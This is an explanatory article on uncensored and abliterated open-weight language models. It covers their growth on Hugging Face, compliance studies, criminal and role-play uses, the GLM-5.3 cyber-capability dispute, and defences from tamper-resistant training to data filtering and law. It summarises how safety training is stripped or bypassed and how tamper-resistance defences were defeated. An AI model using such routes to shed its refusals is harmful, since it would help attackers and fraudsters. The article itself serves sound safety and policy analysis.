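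About as many accounts publish compressed copies of these models as make the models themselves, but the copying is much more concentrated. Most makers published only one model, while three accounts produced 52% of the compressed copies. One of those three accounts belongs to a student and has converted more than 26,000 models of all kinds, so uncensored models are a small part of its output.

All these figures are seriously limited by how the models were classified. OpenAI's GPT-5 sorted the 17,727 search results in a single pass, and 10a Labs did not have people check a sample or measure the error rate. GPT-5 may have counted models that only advertise role-play, and the search will have missed uncensored models whose names don't show that they are uncensored. The growth rate is probably more reliable than the totals, as long as GPT-5 made the same kinds of mistake throughout. But some makers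 put the new tool's name in their models' titles, so the tool may have made uncensored models easier to find as well as easier to make.

Two earlier studies used different methods and definitions. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) counted 8,608 repositories in September 2025, including copies. Hugging Face recorded 43.1 million downloads for them, compared with 38.4 million for a single ordinary Qwen model. Downloads can exceed users, since someone who runs a model on a new machine may download it again. Five accounts supplied more than 60% of the downloads. Sokhansanj also noticed that growth had recently slowed, which makes the jump two months later more striking.

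*Consiglieres in the Shadow*, a study of cybercrime by Lin and colleagues, gives a higher figure of 11,598 models by July 2025. The researchers used software to infer whether a model was uncensored from the models and datasets it was built on. About three quarters of the total were compressed copies. Their definition covers any model without proper safeguards, so they also counted base models that never had safety training. One of these, from Mistral, had nearly 20 million downloads, the most of any model on their list. The list also includes R1 1776, which Perplexity altered so that it would discuss subjects censored in China. 10a Labs' smaller figure for originals, despite its weaknesses, is a better guide to how many people have deliberately removed safeguards.

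### Do they really answer everything?

Both earlier studies tested a sample. Sokhansanj put 50 unsafe requests to 20 modified models and five unmodified ones. In the September 2025 preprint, the modified models complied with 74.1% of the requests, a figure that 10a Labs repeats. The journal version, published a month later, revised this to 80.0%, against 19.2% for the unmodified models. Larger models were no more compliant than smaller ones. These figures include partial compliance, and some of the requests concern Chinese rules on social stability, which the unmodified models often ignored too.

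An AI model graded these answers as well, but Sokhansanj first compared its grades with his own on 300 of them. The two sets of grades agreed on whether the tested model had complied in 99.7% of cases. He chose leading models from each family and favoured large and recent ones, so the 20 he tested were not a random sample.

Lin and colleagues got similar results from 84 uncensored models and 22 ordinary ones. The uncensored models answered 69% of 55 harmful requests without a stock refusal phrase, and the ordinary models answered 23%. The two studies suggest that a typical uncensored model still fails to comply with a fifth to a third of harmful requests. This is far more than the 2.2% that Venice.ai reports for its edition of Dolphin, though the requests were different.

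In Sokhansanj's test, a DeepSeek model with 14 billion parameters complied with 39% of the requests, while no other unmodified model exceeded 18%. DeepSeek made it by training a Qwen model on the output of its much larger R1. It also refused least in Halloran's study before any changes. DeepSeek's training may have accidentally weakened the model's refusals, as training on Alpaca's data did to Llama 2's.

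### What people build with them

10a Labs also searched GitHub, where programmers share code, and found 1,643 applications that use or recommend an uncensored model. General chatbots made up 37% of them, while cybersecurity tools and document-processing programs made up 16% each. Of the applications, 30% used or recommended Dolphin, more than any other family. The company attributes this mainly to convenience, because Ollama, a popular program for running models on a personal computer, offers Dolphin by default. New applications began to multiply in mid-2025, months before the automated tool appeared, so an abundance of new models did not set off the growth.

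The company classed 25% of the applications as explicitly malicious. This figure needs the most caution because the definition covers hacking, fraud and malware, but also content that "specifically exploits the absence of safety guardrails", which could describe a good deal of legal erotica. The company classed all the others, including document tools, as "ambiguous", so no application counted as harmless. Most of the projects are obscure, with an average of about seven stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks.

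Lin and colleagues had two security professionals review 229 such applications by hand. Most had benign purposes, and only 14, or 6%, were judged malicious. All 14 were for role-play or storytelling that the researchers labelled "not safe for work", and one imitates Hitler. The gap between 6% and 25% may partly reflect a real change, since 10a Labs searched later and more widely. But the definitions also differ, and only the 6% figure comes from human reviewers.

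Lin and colleagues confirmed that 52 commercial web applications ran on uncensored models, including 37 for role-play with the same label and 10 that helped with hacking or malicious code. One role-play service with more than 14,000 active users offered two Dolphin models under other names, and users had created prompts for it that involved the sexual abuse of children. The researchers also found 32 listings about uncensored models on three underground forums. In some, experienced users taught beginners to set up their own models instead of buying criminal chatbots.

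This is good evidence that some criminals use uncensored models, but we can't tell from it how many do, or how much harm follows. Websites and forum posts are visible, but a model on someone's own computer works without the internet and sends no data to its developer, according to an NPR report on abliterated models published by WYSU (2026), an American public radio station. The report noted that people can download such models openly from Hugging Face and GitHub. Andy Ogles, a member of the US House of Representatives, had said they were available on "kind of the black market" after he and other members watched a demonstration in late April.

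## What can developers, hosting sites and governments do?

In 2023, an uncensored model was at best a mediocre assistant. By 2026, open-weight models could carry out parts of a cyber attack on their own, so removing their refusals mattered more.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, measures how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, whose weights stay with the developer. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap in cyber abilities at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

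The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks in skills such as analysing a program or attacking a website. GLM-5.2, the Z.ai model that Hugging Face used after its break-in, did about as well on these as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older. The higher figure comes from simulated company networks. A full attack on one of them has 32 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours, and GLM-5.2 got only about as far as the older Opus 4.5. These networks had no active defenders, so the test is weak evidence of how the model would do against well-guarded companies. A separate comparison by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), also puts the model's cyber abilities level with those of Opus 4.6.

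AISI treats the gap between closed and open-weight models as time to prepare. Defenders who can use the best closed models have a few months to repair weaknesses before anyone can download a similar model and strip out its safeguards.

### The dispute over GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced the next version, GLM-5.3, on 14 August 2026. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, compared it with Claude Mythos Preview, which their employer, Anthropic, had offered only to trusted defenders. According to Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai's model produced 50 working exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) in 410 attempts against browser flaws, a 12% success rate. Mythos Preview produced 56, and the difference of six could easily be chance.

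Fasano and colleagues also got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, using simple techniques that failed against Anthropic's protected models. They quote CAISI's 17 September assessment, which found that GLM-5.3 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model. In October the security firm Irregular reported that GLM-5.3 had completed 3 of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

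GLM-5.3 trails the best closed models. The journalists Baptista and Chen report that in Z.ai's own timed test it completed 130 attack-development tasks in six hours, while Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 completed 247. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Barry puts GLM-5.3 at the wide end of AISI's range.

The Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026) reports in *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* that GLM-5.3, with its safety training removed, complied with every harmful request in testing. But if simple techniques defeat the original's safeguards most of the time, an uncensored version mainly saves an attacker some trouble. Z.ai added most of the risk by publishing such a capable model with weak safeguards, and whoever altered it afterwards added much less.

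Nathan Lambert, a researcher who has trained open models, thought the alarm was exaggerated. In early October, more than a month after Z.ai released the weights, he argued that there was "little public evidence that much has changed". He wrote that even if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos in April, the world would have been "more or less fine", with more security incidents but no sudden collapse.

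A wave of critical software flaws then became public in what some people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, published on 30 October, Lambert (2026) mostly kept to his view but admitted, "I'm nervous about it." He no longer thought "fine" was the right word for an expensive and disruptive change in how companies maintain software. He also pointed out that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. Epoch AI had used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal files from visitors using Firefox, but a criminal would still have to get people to visit it.

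Lambert's first argument works against predictions of immediate catastrophe, because everyone would have noticed one. It is much weaker evidence that criminals weren't using the model, because developers can't see private use and the victim of a break-in may never learn which model the intruder used. The October disclosures don't show whether criminals used it either, since defenders also look for flaws, often with closed models.

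The companies involved also have money at stake. Anthropic sells closed models that compete with Z.ai's, and a dangerous open rival helps it justify restricting Mythos. Z.ai used its high scores on cyber tests to promote GLM-5.3. These interests are a reason to give more weight to CAISI and AISI, which sell no models.

Government tests can date quickly, though. In July the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3, another Chinese release.

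The article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggests that the threat may be smaller than the alarm implies, because Kimi K3 never achieved the most severe kind of exploit in 41 tasks set by the British and American institutes. The best closed models did so in an average of 20 tasks, though CAISI tested the American models with their safeguards switched off. Within weeks, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on the same tasks in Z.ai's tests, compared with 32.2% for Kimi K3.

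### What can developers do before release?

A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer monitor use, block suspicious requests or ban customers, so any protection has to be built into the model or put in place before release.

Developers can try to make safety training harder to undo. Tamirisa and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, built simulated attacks into the training. In each round they fine-tuned a copy of the model on harmful material, as an attacker would, and measured how much of the protection survived. They then adjusted the original so the same attack would achieve less, and trained it on ordinary material to keep it useful. In their tests, the protection withstood hundreds of steps of hostile fine-tuning.

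However, when Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and a similar one in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, they found that small changes to the attack could defeat both. Sometimes a different random order of the training examples was enough. Developers have to guess what attackers will try before releasing the weights, and attackers can then keep trying new methods on them. Tamper resistance may make it harder for a casual hobbyist to remove the safeguards, but a single successful attacker can publish the modified model for everyone else.

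A more promising approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents related to biological threats from the original training data and trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on the rest. The filtered models did much worse on questions about biological threats and no worse on unrelated tasks. They resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. Abliteration can't restore this knowledge, because it removes refusals and adds no facts. In principle, such a model could refuse nothing, as Hartford wanted, and still give little help to someone planning a biological attack.

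The filtered models could still use dangerous information when the researchers included it in the prompt, so a model with a search tool might find what its training left out. Filtering also suits some subjects better than others. A developer can remove papers on dangerous viruses without harming a model's ability to write software, but attacking software takes largely the same skills as writing and repairing it. Filtering the original data would also not have prevented GLM-5.3's gains, because Z.ai produced them entirely by fine-tuning GLM-5.2, partly on tasks that rewarded it for finding security flaws.

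Developers can also test a version of the model that they have deliberately made more dangerous. Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers fine-tuned the larger one to be as capable as possible in biology and cyber attacks. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) reports that the fine-tuned version still did worse than OpenAI's closed o3 model, which was below the company's threshold for high risk. The fine-tuned version was slightly better at biology than existing open models, but not by enough to stop the release.

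This is the right test for a model that strangers will retrain, because it measures what the model can do after they have removed its refusals. But it only informs the decision to release and offers no protection afterwards. Comparing each model with existing open models also lets the risk grow a great deal over time if every developer accepts a small increase over the last release.

Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, and meanwhile gave selected security partners access. A researcher at Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) adds that Z.ai's protections included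 screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work and training it to reject malicious tasks. Only the training is part of the weights, so anyone who runs the model on their own hardware can leave out the screening and monitoring.

Two weeks gives the chosen partners time to find some flaws, but fixing them and getting customers to install the fixes often takes longer. The delay doesn't seem to have produced strong safeguards either, judging by Anthropic's results in September. A delay closer to AISI's four to seven months would help defenders more, but Z.ai would lose much of its advantage over competitors.

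### What can hosting sites remove?

Hugging Face can make a model harder to find, but it can't recall copies that people have downloaded. Its content policy gives it wide discretion to disable content and close accounts, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, a summary by a service that tracks websites' terms. The policy also requires users to reduce the risks before they upload anything that could generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. 何 reports that it prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code.

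The word "designed" leaves it unclear whether most uncensored models are covered. A general model without refusals may write malicious code on request, but its maker can say it was designed for fiction or research. In July 2026, according to Stokel-Walker, more than 6,500 models on the site were tagged as abliterated or uncensored. NPR had reported in May that the number of abliterated models had grown from about 600 in 2024 to more than 6,000. ThreatDown's *Guardrail-Free AI Has Gone Mainstream, Fueling a New Era of Cybercrime* found a similar number of models that advertised a lack of guardrails, with more than 22 million downloads in 30 days. Tags probably miss many others, since 10a Labs had already counted far more by March.

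Hugging Face does sometimes remove models. In early October it removed a version of GLM-5.3 whose maker advertised it for offensive cyber operations. But 何 reports that other unrestricted models from the same maker stayed up, including a version of GLM-5.3 that supposedly refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. If Hugging Face removed the first model because of its advertising, the maker of a similar model can avoid removal by describing it more carefully.

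The company's record on sexual deepfakes is similar. Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* found in June 2026 that the site had removed some tools after earlier press investigations but still hosted many others. In July, the research group AI Forensics reported that seven of nine image-editing tools on the site produced fake nude images without any attempt to bypass their safeguards. This drew the attention of regulators in the EU and Britain, according to the OECD's *Hugging Face AI Models Used for Generating Non-Consensual Deepfake Nudes* (2026).

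Under a stricter policy, hosting sites could test what models do instead of relying on their descriptions. They could also focus on the few accounts that supply most downloads, though others might take their place. Part of the burden would fall on legitimate users. Alan Woodward, who wants Hugging Face to discuss its hosting policy, accepts that unrestricted models help security professionals investigate flaws. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, told Transformer that the benefits don't outweigh the risks. Andy Arditi suggested looking for a middle way that would let people customise a model without removing nearly all its restrictions.

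Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face makes these choices more important, and Stokel-Walker notes that it has increased scrutiny of how the site applies its policy. Nvidia sells the processors on which many people run open models, so it gains when those models are popular. It also has far more to lose from a scandal than a small start-up does, and it is hard to predict which consideration will matter more.

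### Which laws reach a hobbyist?

American policy has mostly favoured open weights. In July 2024, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, a report from the Biden administration's Commerce Department, found too little evidence to justify restricting them. It advised the government to monitor the risks and prepare to act if they grew, but it put no duties on people who modify models. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open-weight models more explicitly.

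California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires developers of the most powerful models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. It applies only to developers who use more than 10²⁶ computing operations, far more than any hobbyist could afford.

Under the European Union's AI Act, someone who modifies a general-purpose model can become legally responsible for the modification. This normally happens when the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original model, according to the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025.

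Hartford's work shows how high that threshold is. Meta trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on about a trillion tokens. If each of the 70,000 examples in WizardLM's data had been 1,000 tokens long and Hartford had gone through them three times, he would have trained the model on 210 million tokens, or about 0.02% of Meta's total. Because the model's size stayed the same, he would have used roughly the same percentage of Meta's computing. Abliteration needs even less. The rule measures computing rather than behaviour, so a company that uses a lot of computing to adapt a model for hospitals might become responsible for its changes, while someone who removes every refusal does not.

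The Act has more influence over the original developer. Companies whose models pose what the Act calls systemic risk must assess and reduce that risk even if they publish the weights. The Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. These rules could affect what a company like Z.ai releases in Europe, but they wouldn't remove copies already circulating.

Criminal law can apply to individuals regardless of how much computing power they use. In February 2025 the British government announced plans to make it illegal to possess, create or distribute AI tools designed to generate child sexual abuse material, punishable by up to five years in prison. As with Hugging Face's policy, the scope depends largely on the word "designed". Such an offence can cover a model built to generate this material, but probably not a general-purpose model whose maker only removed its refusals.

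In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees called American companies' use of Chinese open models a security risk. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, they recommended barring these models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American alternatives. Contractors would have to comply, but hobbyists could still download Qwen or GLM. Better American open models would also give people more models to uncensor.

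Some security experts think governments should put their effort elsewhere. A commentary in Lawfare calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and urges governments to strengthen their own systems and those of private companies. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, accepts that removing safety training can make open models more useful to attackers than closed ones. But he argues that defenders gain more than attackers from wide access because they outnumber them, have more computing power and can check their software before releasing it.

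That advantage depends on defenders acting in time. A large software company can search its code with the newest closed model, while a small hospital may take months to install the fix. Better software also does little to protect someone who is deceived by a fraudster or whose photograph a stranger turns into pornography. Protecting them depends more on the police and on the platforms where the fraud or the image appears.
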